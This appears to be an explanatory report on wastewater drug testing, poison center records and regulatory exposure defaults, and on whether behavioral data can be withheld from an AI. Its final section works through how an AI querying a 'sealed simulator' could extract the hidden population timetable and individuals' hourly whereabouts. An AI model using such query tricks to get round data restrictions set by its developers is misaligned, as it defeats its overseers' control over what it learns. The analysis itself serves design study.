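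A city's sewage contains a pooled urine sample from everyone who uses its toilets. The European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) publishes yearly results from a network of researchers who test it for drugs. EUDA's *Wastewater analysis and drugs* (2026) describes the method, called back-calculation:

1. Researchers collect untreated sewage over 24 hours and measure the concentration of a drug or of a metabolite, a substance that the body makes from it.
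2. They multiply the concentration by the day's flow of sewage, which gives the daily load.
3. They multiply the load by a correction factor to get the amount of the drug that people took.
4. They divide by the population that the sewer serves.

For cocaine, researchers measure benzoylecgonine, its main metabolite in urine. The correction factor allows for the different weights of the two molecules and for the share of a dose that leaves the body in this form. If that share is 29%, the factor is

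(303 / 289) / 0.29 ≈ 3.6.

Suppose the sewage of a city of 500,000 contains 1 µg of benzoylecgonine per liter and flows at 100,000 m³, or 100 million liters, a day:

- Metabolite: 1 µg/L × 100,000,000 L = 100 g
- Cocaine: 100 g × 3.6 = 360 g
- Per 1,000 people: 360 g / 500 = 0.72 g, or 720 mg a day

The concentration is realistic, as *A new wide-scope, multi-biomarker wastewater-based epidemiology analytical method* reports an average of 1.6 µg/L over a week of sampling. EUDA does not correct its published figures for excretion, so its data would show this city at 200 mg of metabolite per 1,000 people rather than 720 mg of cocaine.

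The 360 g could come from 3,600 people taking 100 mg each or 360 people taking a gram each, and researchers can't tell which from the sewage. The correction factor is also uncertain. If people excrete 35% of a dose as benzoylecgonine instead of 29%, the estimate drops to 300 g.

The population estimate is another large source of error, because commuters and tourists use toilets in cities where they don't live. *Drug Use Patterns in Wastewater and Socioeconomic and Demographic Indicators* (Zhuang, Moshi and colleagues, 2024) covers the Las Vegas area, which has 2.4 million residents and 50 million visitors a year. If visitors stay for three days on average (an invented figure), about 410,000 are in town on a typical day. Dividing total drug use by the number of residents alone would then overstate use per person by 17%.

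Better population counts require more data about people. EUDA mentions work that used mobile phone data to estimate who was present. Jagadeesan, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic-Driven Wastewater-Based Epidemiology*, combined the British census, patient registrations and sewage chemistry, and reduced the uncertainty to as little as 1.5% in larger areas. Researchers can also estimate the population from a substance that people excrete at a steady rate. *Drug consumption in German cities and municipalities during the COVID-19 lockdown* found that cotinine, a breakdown product of nicotine, was among the steadiest substances it measured in German sewage. If researchers used cotinine to count people, though, a successful campaign against smoking would make the population appear to shrink.

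### Weekends and closed nightclubs

EUDA's latest results cover about 115 European cities, most of which took samples during one week between March and May 2025. Comparisons with 2024 include only cities with data for both years.

| Drug | Change in load since 2024 | Pattern over the week |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | +22% | Higher from Friday to Monday in over 75% of cities |
| MDMA (ecstasy) | −16% | Higher from Friday to Monday in over 75% of cities |
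| Ketamine | +41% | Higher from Friday to Monday in about half of cities |
| Cannabis | Stable | Fairly even |
| Amphetamine, methamphetamine | Little change | Fairly even |

The average for cocaine hides a good deal of variation. Of 85 cities, 48 reported an increase, 21 no change and 16 a decrease.

An AI given only the dates and concentrations in these data could infer that human life has a seven-day cycle and that people take some drugs mainly during one part of it. It might also infer that MDMA use falls when nightclubs close, but that rule would be unreliable. In 2020, when many countries closed their nightclubs, MDMA loads fell in 24 of 49 cities and rose in 18. EUDA suggests that the closures may explain the falls.

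### From sewage to social class

In *Social, demographic, and economic correlates of food and chemical consumption* (2019), Choi, Tscharke and colleagues compared sewage samples with Australian census data. They took the samples during the census week of 2016 and measured 42 substances linked to diet, drugs, medicines and lifestyle. The samples came from 22 treatment plants, according to Inverse's *Scientists can tell how wealthy you are by examining your sewage*.

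Signs of caffeine, citrus fruit and dietary fiber rose strongly with an area's socioeconomic advantage. Tramadol (an opioid painkiller), atenolol (a heart and blood pressure drug) and pregabalin (for nerve pain and epilepsy) were more common in disadvantaged areas. Atenolol was also more common in areas with a higher median age, so its link with disadvantage might partly reflect older residents.

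Choi and colleagues correlated each of 42 substances with 42 census measures, including the index of advantage and the median age, which makes 1,764 pairs. Even if no substance were related to any measure, about 88 pairs would pass a 5% significance test by chance, so the weaker correlations need confirmation from other data.

Correlations between areas may also not apply to individuals. In one invented district, 70% of people are rich, and the rich drink two cups of coffee a day while the poor drink three, for an average of 2.3. In another, 20% are rich, and the rich drink one cup while the poor drink two, for an average of 1.8. Average consumption is higher in the richer district, yet in both districts the rich drink less than the poor. A learner with only sewage and census averages would wrongly infer that rich people drink more coffee than poor people.

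Wastewater testing reveals more when the sewer serves fewer people. Researchers have tested the wastewater of schools, workplaces and prisons, and EUDA warns that this can identify a particular group. Testing can also detect a growing range of habits. In *Advancing analytical methodologies for the determination of lifestyle and dietary biomarkers*, Jambrosic, Zupanovic and colleagues (2026) developed methods for measuring food markers alongside those for substances such as alcohol and nicotine.

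### Why a filter misses proxies

A filter based on variable names would delete a column called "smoking" but leave one called "cotinine". A filter based on topics would delete an article on why people smoke but keep a table of blood chemistry. Even with cotinine on the list of forbidden names, a learner could combine the many other measurements that carry some information about smoking.

Suppose 10% of people smoke, so the odds that someone smokes are 1 to 9. Three clues, such as a certain pattern in the retina, a blood reading and a diagnosis, are each three times as common among smokers. If the clues are independent, the odds for a person with all three are

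(1 / 9) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3,

or 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%. No single clue raises it above 25%, so a developer who checked the variables one at a time might consider all of them harmless. Real clues overlap and add less than this, but an AI could have hundreds of them.

Deleting every variable that correlates with smoking would remove lung cancer, heart disease and much of the biology the AI is supposed to learn. The developer also can't list the proxies in advance. *Socioeconomic status and public health in Australia* (2022) related census traits to substances in sewage without choosing the substances beforehand, and a machine learning system would look for patterns the same way.

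Testing a model is more informative than reading its list of variables. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* measures how strongly a medical imaging model encodes a sensitive attribute. A developer could similarly delete the smoking column and then try to train a predictor of smoking on the remaining data. If the predictor works, the data still contain information about smoking, but a failure wouldn't rule this out because a different predictor might work.

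This information is mostly about acts, however. A cotinine reading is close to an individual record because it shows that one person took in nicotine within the past few days, while the cocaine load in a city's sewage is a statistic about the population's behavior. An AI that knew biochemistry could infer from either measurement that people consume the substance, but not whether someone smoked to calm down or to keep a friend company.

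### When averaging and noise help

Averaging removes differences within a group but not between groups. If the developer supplies weekly drug loads instead of daily ones, an assessor cannot recover the weekend pattern. The difference between rich and poor districts remains unless the developer also averages over districts. An assessor looking for the people with the highest exposure needs some of those differences, so each averaging step makes the data less useful.

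Averages can also reveal individuals when someone compares two of them. Suppose the average cotinine level of 100 workers is 40 ng/mL, and the average of the same group without one man is 38. His level is

100 × 40 − 99 × 38 = 238 ng/mL,

and he smokes. Differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting such disclosures, adds random noise to each published figure, in proportion to how much one person could change it. If readings can go up to 500, one person can shift the average of 100 people by at most 5 ng/mL. Noise of about that size in each average would throw off the calculation of his level by hundreds of ng/mL. For an average of 10,000 people, noise of about 0.05 ng/mL gives the same protection and hardly affects the result.

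This protects the man but does little to keep an AI ignorant of people in general. The method is designed to preserve population patterns, such as how smoking varies with age or income. The developer of a STEM AI might want to withhold those patterns.

The developer could instead add noise to each person's reading. Hiding a smoker whose reading is 200 ng/mL would take noise of a similar size, which would obscure the 13 ng/mL or less that nonsmokers get from other people's smoke. The AI would then have great difficulty studying the effects of secondhand smoke, but with enough readings and a description of the noise, it could still estimate how many people smoke.

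## Poison center and injury records

American poison centers record intention as well as exposure. When a parent calls about a toddler who has bitten into a detergent packet, or a hospital calls about a teenager who has taken an overdose, the person who answers enters a code for the reason. The codes separate accidents from deliberate acts, and some specify a motive. Time diaries, job histories and sewage samples don't include this information, and a blood test can show that someone took in a drug but not whether they meant to.

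### From a phone call to a record

The National Poison Data System (NPDS) combines the records of all U.S. poison centers. It holds more than 83 million cases and gains over 6,600 a day, according to America's Poison Centers' *Poison Exposure Data Dashboards*. Gummin, Mowry and colleagues (2023), in *2022 Annual Report of the National Poison Data System*, describe how a call becomes a record:

1. A caller describes what happened. About two thirds of cases come from the caller's own home and nearly a quarter from health care facilities, so the caller is often a parent, nurse or doctor and not the patient.
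2. A specialist, usually a nurse or pharmacist, judges the danger and gives advice. To sit the certification exam, specialists must first work 1,200 hours at a center and handle 2,000 human cases.
3. The specialist enters the details in an electronic record during the case, and the center's software sends them to the national database, typically within five minutes.
4. If the case calls for it, the center phones back to check on the patient. In 2022, centers did this in 44% of cases.
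5. The center closes the case when it needs no more follow-up or can't learn anything further. Most cases close within hours, but a hospital case can stay open for months.

Poison centers handled 2,092,689 human exposures in 2024, according to the National Capital Poison Center's *National poison center statistics, 2024*. Of these, 77.8% were unintentional and 17.7% were intentional. Most of the rest were adverse reactions or had no known reason. Nearly all exposures among children under six (99.2%) were unintentional, while most among teenagers (60.2%) were intentional.

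The patient died or suffered a life-threatening or disabling effect in 7.6% of intentional cases, about 25 times the rate of 0.3% in unintentional cases. Because unintentional cases are far more common, intentional cases accounted for only about six times as many of these serious outcomes.

### What the reason codes distinguish

The 2022 report by Gummin and colleagues gives definitions and counts for each code. These are the ones that matter most for intention:

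| Reason code | What the specialist has to judge | Cases in 2022 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintentional, general | An accident that fits no narrower code | 930,488 | 45.1% |
| Therapeutic error | A mistake with a medicine, such as the wrong dose or the wrong person | 331,539 | 16.1% |
| Unintentional misuse | Wrong use of something other than a medicine, with an exposure the person did not foresee | 176,895 | 8.6% |
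| Suspected suicide | Wrong use for reasons that seem "self-destructive or manipulative" | 275,504 | 13.3% |
| Intentional misuse | Deliberate wrong use, but not for a psychological effect | 53,316 | 2.6% |
| Intentional abuse | Deliberate wrong use, probably to get high | 44,650 | 2.2% |
| Intentional, unknown | A deliberate act with an unknown motive | 16,416 | 0.8% |

Other codes cover workplace accidents, stings, food poisoning and a few rarer events. One of them, "malicious", applies to people whom someone else meant to harm.

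Poison center specialists can code the same act differently depending on what the person knew. A man who breathes in too much insecticide because he sprayed it in a closed room is a case of unintentional misuse. If he knew he was using far too much and did it anyway to get rid of the ants, a specialist might code it as intentional misuse. The chemical and the dose could be identical in both cases, and the specialist has only the caller's account to distinguish them.

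Even codes that seem simple require the specialist to judge what the person understood. A toddler who eats a detergent packet usually means to put it in their mouth, but the specialist codes this as unintentional because the child didn't know it was harmful. The code for suspected suicide covers both people who wanted to die and people who wanted to affect someone else.

### Missing calls and mistaken intent

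The National Poison Data System (NPDS) includes only cases reported to a poison center. It leaves out people who searched online instead of calling, and cases handled by poison centers' own web tools. It also misses many people who went straight to a hospital or died before anyone could call. The National Safety Council reports nearly 1.8 million emergency department visits for nonfatal poisoning in 2023 and 75,791 poisoning deaths in 2024. In 2022, NPDS recorded 632,063 cases treated in health care facilities and 3,255 deaths. The years and definitions differ, but NPDS contains only a small fraction of the deaths, many of which are opioid overdoses.

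The specialist may also get the intention wrong. A patient who is ashamed, or afraid of a psychiatric ward, may call a deliberate act an accident, and a relative may do so on the patient's behalf. Suppose 300 of 1,000 adult cases are deliberate and a fifth of those people say it was an accident. The database will show 240 deliberate cases and 760 accidents, 60 of them mislabeled. If the serious outcome rates for 2024 were the true ones, the supposed accidents would include

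700 × 0.003 + 60 × 0.076 ≈ 6.7 serious cases,

or 0.9% of 760. Accidents would look about three times as dangerous as they are, because of 60 wrong labels.

Specialists do not always learn enough about a case to choose the right reason code. The doctors who review children's deaths for NPDS say that in many cases neither the code nor the written account captures the circumstances, and they want more information from the police and child protection services. The Oregon Poison Center's *2025 OPC Annual Report* (2026) counts 71% of the center's intentional cases as suspected suicides, almost exactly the national share in 2022. It warns that the raw data behind its figures are not meant for research, and advises anyone who wants to use them to talk to the center first about how it codes cases.

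### From a sample of hospitals to a national estimate

The National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) covers injuries that reach a hospital, whether or not anyone called a poison center. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for product safety, runs it with a sample of about 100 hospitals. It divides the country's emergency departments into groups by size, with a separate group for children's hospitals, and draws some hospitals from each. Every case then gets a weight, roughly the number of similar cases in the country that it stands for:

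National estimate = Σ (weight × number of sampled cases), summed over the hospitals.

Suppose the sampled large hospitals treat 10 eye burns from a product, the small hospitals 6 and the children's hospitals 40, and their cases carry weights of 20, 80 and 5 respectively (all invented figures). The estimate is 200 + 480 + 200 = 880 injuries. Children's hospitals supplied 40 of the 56 records but account for less than a quarter of the estimate. One extra case at a small hospital would add 80 injuries, so estimates for rare injuries can jump from year to year. The CPSC treats an estimate below 1,200, or one based on fewer than 20 cases, as unreliable.

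Each record has codes for age, sex, diagnosis, body part, place and the products involved, followed by a short narrative that a coder writes from the hospital chart. An invented narrative might read, "3 YOF squeezed laundry packet while mom loaded washer, burst, liquid in L eye. Dx corneal burn." The narrative gives the sequence of events, which the codes do not. A designer can see from it that the packet burst in the child's hand while a parent was nearby.

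Some of the hospitals also collected data for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on injuries that involved no product, including whether each injury was an accident, an assault or self-harm.

### Staff and status

NPDS still publishes annual reports, with its usual delay. America's Poison Centers (2026), the centers' national association, announced the 2024 report in May 2026, and that report was still the newest on its *Annual Reports* list in August. New editions normally appear in December. In the announcement, the association counts 53 centers, while National Capital Poison Center counts 55 for the same year.

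The federal agencies behind NEISS lost staff and commissioners in 2025. In April, the health department laid off much of the staff of the CDC's injury center, which used NEISS data on whether injuries were intentional. In May, President Trump dismissed three of the CPSC's five commissioners, and his administration proposed moving the agency's work into the health department. The product injury sample belongs to the CPSC, so the CDC cuts threaten it less than the wider injury collection.

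### Laundry detergent packets

Single-use packets of liquid detergent became common in American homes in 2012. They are small, soft and often brightly colored, and the film around them dissolves when wet. A child who bites or squeezes one can squirt concentrated detergent into the throat or eye. *Pediatric Exposure to Laundry Detergent Pods* (Valdez et al., 2014) found 17,230 cases among children under six in the National Poison Data System (NPDS) for 2012 and 2013. Of these children, 769 were hospitalized, 102 needed a breathing tube and one died.

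Haring, Sheffield and Frattaroli (2017) used NEISS to study eye burns from laundry detergent packets in children aged three and four. Their national estimate of these burns rose from 12 in 2012 to 480 in 2015. The 2012 estimate is too small to rely on, since it may represent a single child in the sample, but such a large increase is hard to attribute to chance alone.

In 2013, manufacturers began using opaque tubs and lids that are harder to open. In 2015, the standards organization ASTM published a voluntary standard calling for containers that are hard for children to open and see into, a stronger, slower-dissolving film containing a bitter substance, and warning labels.

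Gaw and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Interventions and Liquid Laundry Detergent Packet Exposures*, compared NPDS counts from before and after the interventions. Cases among children under six rose by 110% from 2012 to 2015, then fell by 18% by 2017, when they were still about 73% above the 2012 level.

The timing of the decline fits the standard, but the study had no comparison group, and parents had also heard years of warnings. The count also depends on reporting. If the share of parents who call a center had dropped from 50% to 41%, recorded cases would have fallen by 18% even if the number of accidents had stayed the same. But if more families were buying packets in 2017 than in 2015, the risk per packet fell by more than 18%.

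Cases among people aged six and over kept rising throughout the period, and some were deliberate. In the first 15 days of January 2018, when videos of teenagers biting packets as a dare were spreading online, poison centers reported 39 intentional cases among 13- to 19-year-olds, compared with 53 in all of 2017. A stiff lid does little to stop teenagers who want to open it. Consumer Reports counted eight deaths from swallowing packets between 2012 and early 2017, six of them among adults with dementia. They may have mistaken the packets for food. If so, a duller color might protect people with dementia better than a warning they can't follow.

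### A limit on the size of a painkiller pack

In September 1998, the UK limited the pack sizes of a common painkiller sold in shops and pharmacies, mainly to reduce deaths from self-poisoning. The drug remained easy to buy, but people were likely to have less of it at home.

Hawton and colleagues (2013), in the *BMJ*, estimated the effect in England and Wales with an interrupted time series. This method fits a trend to the period before a change, extends it, and measures how far later figures depart from it. In a standard form,

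deaths in quarter t = a + b × t + c × L + d × L × (t − t₀),

where L is 0 before the law and 1 after it, and t₀ is the quarter when the law began. The number b is the earlier trend, c is any sudden drop, and d is any change in the trend.

The researchers used quarterly deaths from 1993 to 2009 and estimated 17 fewer deaths per quarter after the law than the earlier trend predicted (95% confidence interval 9 to 25), a fall of 43%. Over the 45 quarters after the law, this comes to 765 fewer deaths, with an interval of roughly 400 to 1,100.

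Intention was uncertain here as well. A coroner who can't establish that someone meant to die may return an open verdict, so Hawton and colleagues counted those deaths together with suicides. The effect was similar when they added deaths recorded as accidents, so the result doesn't depend on coroners judging every person's intention correctly.

The main criticism is that something besides the pack limit may have contributed to the fall. Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *PLoS Medicine*, found that deaths from other kinds of poisoning also declined after 1998. Hawton and colleagues later adjusted for trends in other poisoning deaths and in suicide overall, and their estimate changed little. But it still relies on projecting a trend from less than six years over the following eleven. The direction of the effect seems fairly secure, but the figure of 765 is much less so.

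The lasting fall in deaths suggests that many suicide attempts are impulsive and rely on what is at hand. If everyone who attempted suicide had a settled plan, a small inconvenience should have made little difference, or deaths by other means should have risen to match. Deisenhammer and colleagues (2009) also found signs of impulsiveness when they interviewed 82 people in Austria after a suicide attempt. Nearly half said that ten minutes or less had passed between first thinking of the attempt and making it, though their memories may be unreliable and people who died could not be interviewed. The death counts also can't separate crises that passed before an attempt from attempts that were survivable because the pack was smaller. Both are reasons to keep the limit on pack size, but only the first is evidence that attempts are impulsive.

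### An intention without its reasons

A model trained on NPDS would learn that people sometimes harm themselves deliberately, that this is more common among teenagers than small children, and that such cases are more often severe. Each case is an individual record with one entry about the person's state of mind. From the pack limit, the model would also learn that fewer people die when homes contain less of a dangerous drug. An AI could infer from this that some decisions to self-harm are brief and easy to interrupt. This is psychological knowledge, and it is sensitive because it concerns people when they are most vulnerable.

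The model would have no information about why any of these people acted, so it could not distinguish a girl who had been bullied at school from one who had been ill for years, though they might need different help. It would also learn how specialists judge callers. If specialists readily believe an elderly man who says he confused his pills but question a teenager who says the same, the model will treat part of that difference as a real difference between age groups.

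Without any of these records, a product designer would have only the chemistry. Laboratory tests can show that a detergent burns the eye, but not that toddlers squeeze the packets until they burst. The designer would have to guess this or wait for lawsuits. Withholding only the reason code would matter less for products that mainly harm small children, because a designer who assumed that an exposure in that group was unintentional would be right 99.2% of the time. It would matter more for products that adults and teenagers use. America's Poison Centers reports 1,195 exposures to chocolates, gummies and similar products made with psychedelic mushrooms between January 2023 and June 2025, and 68.5% of the people involved had used them intentionally. Those people needed an accurate list of ingredients, while anyone who mistook the chocolate for ordinary candy needed different packaging. Without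 the code, a designer can't see how many cases each change might prevent.

Deleting the intention code would still leave information about intention in the data. NPDS also records where patients received care, including 93,225 admissions to psychiatric facilities in 2022. A model could predict many of the deleted codes from this field and the patient's age.

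## Default scenarios in place of behavioral data

A developer who doesn't want an AI to see diaries, diet surveys or poison records could give it fixed assumptions about people instead. Regulators have used such assumptions for decades, because they often have to judge a chemical before anyone has studied how people use it. They imagine someone with high exposure, and if that person would be safe, they assume nearly everyone else would be too.

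### Imaginary people with high exposure

The most cautious default scenario is the maximally exposed individual. For air pollution from a factory, this person was traditionally assumed to breathe the air at the most polluted spot outside the fence, 24 hours a day for 70 years. The assessor needs almost no information about behavior, because hardly any real behavior could lead to a higher exposure.

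EPA's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund* (1989), written for the federal program that cleans up hazardous waste sites, uses a milder standard. Its "reasonable maximum exposure" is the highest exposure reasonably expected at a site, and it combines high values for some inputs with average values for others. EPA later added standard default values because assessors could otherwise describe people's behavior differently from one site to the next. EPA generally sees no need for action at a site if, at the reasonable maximum exposure, the cancer risk is below 1 in 10,000 and the dose is below the reference dose.

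EPA's radiation standard for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, describes a hypothetical person who lives above the most contaminated groundwater and drinks 2 liters of well water a day. This person eats and lives like the current residents of nearby Amargosa Valley, and the Department of Energy has to survey those residents and use their averages. The repository would stay dangerous for many thousands of years, so the assessment applies the town's present habits to people in the distant future.

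### Default values for workers and consumers in Europe

REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, requires companies to register any substance that they make or import in quantities above 1 tonne a year. From 10 tonnes they must also assess its safety, and for substances classified as hazardous this includes estimating exposure in every identified use. Schlueter and Tischer (2020), in *Validity of Tier 1 Modelling Tools and Impacts on Exposure Assessments*, describe how companies do this in tiers:

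1. The company starts with a simple "tier 1" tool, which should give estimates above the real exposure. For a worker, the inputs include a process category, such as applying glue with a roller or brush, and whether a fan extracts the fumes.
2. If the estimate is below the safe level, the company can stop.
3. If not, it can add protective measures, use a more detailed model, measure the exposure, or study the hazard further.

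Almost all the exposure estimates that companies submit come from generic models, mostly from one tier 1 tool called ECETOC TRA.

For consumers, assessors can use ConsExpo, the Dutch program described earlier. Its default for cleaning a bathroom is three times a week, or 156 times a year. In one survey, a simulated 75th percentile was 2.7 times a week. In another, the 75th percentile was three to six times a week, after the analysts left out people who said they never clean the bathroom. Leaving them out makes sense for estimating product users' exposure but would overstate how often the whole population cleans.

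The default for floors required a similar choice. In 2006 it was 104 times a year, the typical frequency of twice a week that manufacturers reported. A 1997 study had a 75th percentile of 320 times a year, but it also counted bathrooms and other cleaning. Someone had to decide what counts as cleaning a floor and whether the default should represent a typical person or someone who cleans often. An AI given only the number 104 would not learn the reasons for that decision.

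When RIVM, the Dutch institute behind ConsExpo, compared its 2006 and 2018 defaults for cleaning products, the calculated exposure seemed to fall for some products, including liquid floor cleaner. A product can look safer after the institute revises its assumptions about how people clean. RIVM continues to revise its defaults, most recently in the *Cosmetics Fact Sheet* (2025).

Some defaults involve little everyday behavior. AIHA's *Technical Guidance Summarizes Default Values in EPA Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that EPA has published the values it uses for new chemicals when it lacks specific information. One such value is the amount of a chemical left in process equipment before workers clean it.

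### How caution multiplies

An assessor who chooses a cautious value for every input can get a far more cautious result than intended. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) analyzes this effect for models that multiply several inputs.

Suppose a dose is the product of three independent factors, such as how much of a product people use, how often, and for how many years. Each has a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a normal curve, and all three logarithms have the same standard deviation, σ. The 95th percentile of a normal curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. With all three factors at that level, the logarithm of the dose is

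3 × 1.645σ = 4.935σ

above its median. But independent variations partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √3 × σ ≈ 1.732σ. The result therefore lies

4.935σ / 1.732σ ≈ 2.85

standard deviations above the median, at about the 99.8th percentile. An assessor who meant to describe 1 person in 20 has described about 1 in 460. The table extends the calculation to other cases.

| Number of factors | Each at the 75th percentile | Each at the 90th | Each at the 95th |
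|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 90 | 95 |
| 2 | 83 | 96.5 | 99.0 |
| 3 | 88 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| 5 | 93 | 99.8 | 99.99 |

Oil geologists have the same problem when they estimate reserves. The AAPG Wiki warns that multiplying three 90% values for a field's area, thickness and recoverable oil gives a 98.7% value, not a 90% one.

The percentile doesn't depend on σ, but the size of the overestimate does. If each factor's 84th percentile is twice its median, setting all three factors at their 95th percentiles gives a dose about 31 times the median dose. The true 95th percentile of the dose is 7.2 times the median, so the estimate is too high by a factor of 4.2. To get the true 95th percentile, the assessor would have to set each factor at about its 83rd percentile.

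This calculation assumes that the factors are independent. If the people who use the most of a product also use it most often and for the most years, stacking exaggerates exposure less. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of each pair of factors, the result falls to the 97.8th percentile, and with perfect correlation it is exactly the 95th. The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) gives independence as an example of an assumption that people make without stating it. Treating two variables as unrelated sets their correlation at exactly zero, although it could be anything from −1 to 1. Finding the real value requires recording several habits of the same people, which is the kind of data that defaults are supposed to replace.

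### Default estimates compared with measurements

Tier 1 tools are meant to overestimate exposure, and they often do. In one experiment that Schlueter and Tischer review, researchers sprayed paint containing toluene and measured the toluene in the air. ECETOC TRA's estimate was 3.6 times the measured exposure, and the estimate from a more detailed model was 2.9 times.

Results from real workplaces are less reassuring. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden visited companies and compared typical measured exposures with the tools' 90th percentile estimates. Typical exposures exceeded ECETOC TRA's estimates in 31% of cases, Stoffenmanager's in 17%, and those of the more detailed ART model in 3%. If a 90th percentile estimate is right, only a tenth of individual measurements should exceed it, and typical exposures should do so even less often.

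The errors also seem to concentrate in certain jobs. In a Japanese study of the solvent ethylbenzene, ECETOC TRA's estimates were too low for 3 of 52 manufacturing tasks but for 27 of 85 painting tasks, and the problem cases involved painting ship hulls. On four Dutch building sites where workers laid plastic floors, measured exposure exceeded the estimate in 12 of 14 samples. When the researchers assumed less ventilation and a higher temperature than the official safety assessment had, the estimates were still too low for 10 of the samples.

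Assessors can also disagree about the inputs. In ETEAM, a large German-funded evaluation, assessors using the same tool and the same written description of a workplace generally got results that differed by several orders of magnitude. Much of the difference came from how they chose among vague process categories and dustiness levels. A threefold or fourfold safety margin would do little to offset errors that large.

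ECETOC, the industry body that produces ECETOC TRA, replied that the underestimation was less severe than reported, that some of ETEAM's datasets had few samples, and that ETEAM had assigned some workplaces to the wrong category. Schlueter and Tischer aren't neutral either, since they work for the German institute that funded ETEAM and has a competing tool. But ECETOC's objections don't explain the Swedish, Japanese and Dutch results, which came from separate studies.

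### People whom the default leaves out

A default can be too cautious for most people and still fail to protect some. Suppose fish in a hypothetical lake contain 0.1 µg of a contaminant per gram, and the reference dose is 0.1 µg per kilogram of body weight per day. An 80 kg adult who eats the default amount, 20 g of fish a day, gets 0.025 µg/kg, a quarter of the reference dose. An adult of the same weight who relies on the lake for food and eats 160 g a day gets 0.2 µg/kg, twice the reference dose. Even a default set at the 95th percentile of fish consumption may not protect people who fish for food. If they are 2% of the local population, they could all eat more than the default.

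Most toddlers swallow a little soil from their hands, but some have pica, a habit of eating things that aren't food. If the default is 0.2 g of soil a day and a child eats 5 g, the child's dose from soil is 25 times the default estimate. Assessors can add a separate scenario for these children or for subsistence fishers, but only if they know such people exist.

Too much caution causes a different problem when someone must choose between designs. Suppose the dose from Design A depends on three independent habits, and the dose from Design B depends on one. As before, each habit's 84th percentile is twice its median. The typical dose is 1 unit from A and 5 units from B.

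| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical dose | 1 | 5 |
| True 95th percentile | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| Estimate with every habit at its 95th percentile | 31 | 15.6 |

The default estimates favor B, although B gives typical users five times the dose that A does and highly exposed users about twice the dose. The assessor applied the same rule to both designs, but the rule puts A at a disadvantage because A involves more steps that depend on behavior.

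### The National Research Council on defaults

The National Research Council's 1983 report, which introduced the four steps of risk assessment, recommended uniform default assumptions partly so that nobody could manipulate a result by choosing convenient ones. A 1994 report from the National Academies added that EPA needs principles for departing from a default, because departures could otherwise be ad hoc.

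By 2004, EPA had switched to examining all the relevant data first and using a default only if the data were missing or unusable. The 2009 committee worried that this would cause long delays, because EPA might have to evaluate thousands of studies for one chemical. It recommended that EPA replace a default only when an alternative is "clearly superior". If an alternative is about as plausible as the default, EPA should keep the default but also report the result using the alternative. EPA should also disclose when departing from the default changes which of two chemicals looks safer.

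Most of this advice concerns toxicity, such as whether a tumor in rats predicts cancer in people. Scientists may be unable to settle such questions even after years of research. The committee found exposure defaults easier to justify and less controversial to replace, because surveys can measure how much water people drink.

It also wanted EPA to replace its unstated assumptions with explicit defaults. EPA often treats a chemical that nobody has tested properly as though it posed no risk worth regulating. A company could then switch from a well-studied chemical to an untested one and appear to reduce the risk.

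Critics have long complained that EPA's defaults greatly exaggerate risk, while others have argued that unstated assumptions and differences between people can lead to underestimates. The committee answered that any set of defaults reflects a value judgment about which error is worse, even a set meant to balance the two exactly. Members of the 1994 committee had already split over this. One side thought it prudent to favor overestimates, within reason. The other side, represented by McClellan and North, called debate over which cautious assumption to use a poor substitute for research that would reduce the need for one. This argument is strong for exposure, but the research would be a study of human behavior, so the argument is of little use to a developer who wants to keep such studies away from an AI.

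One member of the 2009 committee went further than the rest and objected to EPA's aim of relying less on defaults. The member argued that a good default summarizes a great deal of evidence rather than filling a gap in it. In 2004, after EPA used data on boron to reduce the chemical's safety factor from 100 to 66, a scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council feared that EPA would come to set safety factors aside based on "a 'scrap of evidence'". Other environmental advocates complained after 2009 that federal agencies had not followed the academy's advice.

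### Three ways to keep behavioral data from an AI

A developer could give an AI fixed defaults, give it only hazard data, or let it consult a sealed simulator that contains the behavioral data and returns only doses. No one seems to have published a test of these options on an AI, so the comparison that follows is based on reasoning alone.

| Option | What the AI could learn about people | Main weakness |
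|---|---|---|
| Fixed defaults | A few habits, as someone else judged them | It can rank designs wrongly and miss unusual people |
| Hazard data alone | Almost nothing about behavior | It can't estimate risk |
| Sealed simulator | Potentially most of the timetable inside | Repeated questions extract the data |

Fixed defaults let the developer keep control of the judgment about people. *Default and Inference Options* describes defaults as a way for an organization to limit the risk of delegating decisions to staff who might decide differently from senior officials. The same reasoning applies to delegating to an AI. But an AI that searches thousands of designs will tend to find ones that score well because of gaps in the defaults. If the defaults leave out home-caught fish, for example, a pesticide that builds up in fish will score as well as one that doesn't. This can happen without the AI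 intending any harm, because it picks the designs with the best scores.

Hazard data alone would reveal the least. McClellan contrasts the hazard-based approach, which is qualitative and requires limited data, with quantitative risk assessment. An AI with only toxicity data could avoid the worst poisons, but it couldn't rank the remaining designs by the harm they would do. For example, it couldn't tell how much harm the strong poison sealed inside a battery would do.

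A sealed simulator could give much better answers. Operators would run a diary-based model such as APEX on a separate machine, the AI would submit a design, and the machine would return the dose. The trouble is that the AI can choose its questions. Suppose the simulator covers 1,000 people, and the AI asks for their total dose from a pollutant that is present only in bedrooms, at 1 µg/m³, from 3 to 4 a.m. The simulator returns 276 µg. From physiology, the AI knows that a sleeping adult breathes about 0.3 m³ of air an hour, so the number of people in bedrooms is

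276 / (1 × 0.3) = 920.

The AI would get an approximate timetable for the whole population from 240 such questions, one for each of ten kinds of place at each of 24 hours. The daytime counts would be rougher because people breathe harder when they are active.

If the simulator returned a separate dose for each person, the AI could work out which hours each person spent in a bedroom. It could ask about a pollutant whose concentration in bedrooms is 1, 2, 4 and 8 µg/m³ in the four hours after midnight. Suppose someone's dose is 3.9 µg. Dividing by 0.3 gives 13, and the only combination of these concentrations that adds up to 13 is 1 + 4 + 8. If people stay in one place for whole hours, this person was in a bedroom for the first, third and fourth hours but not the second.

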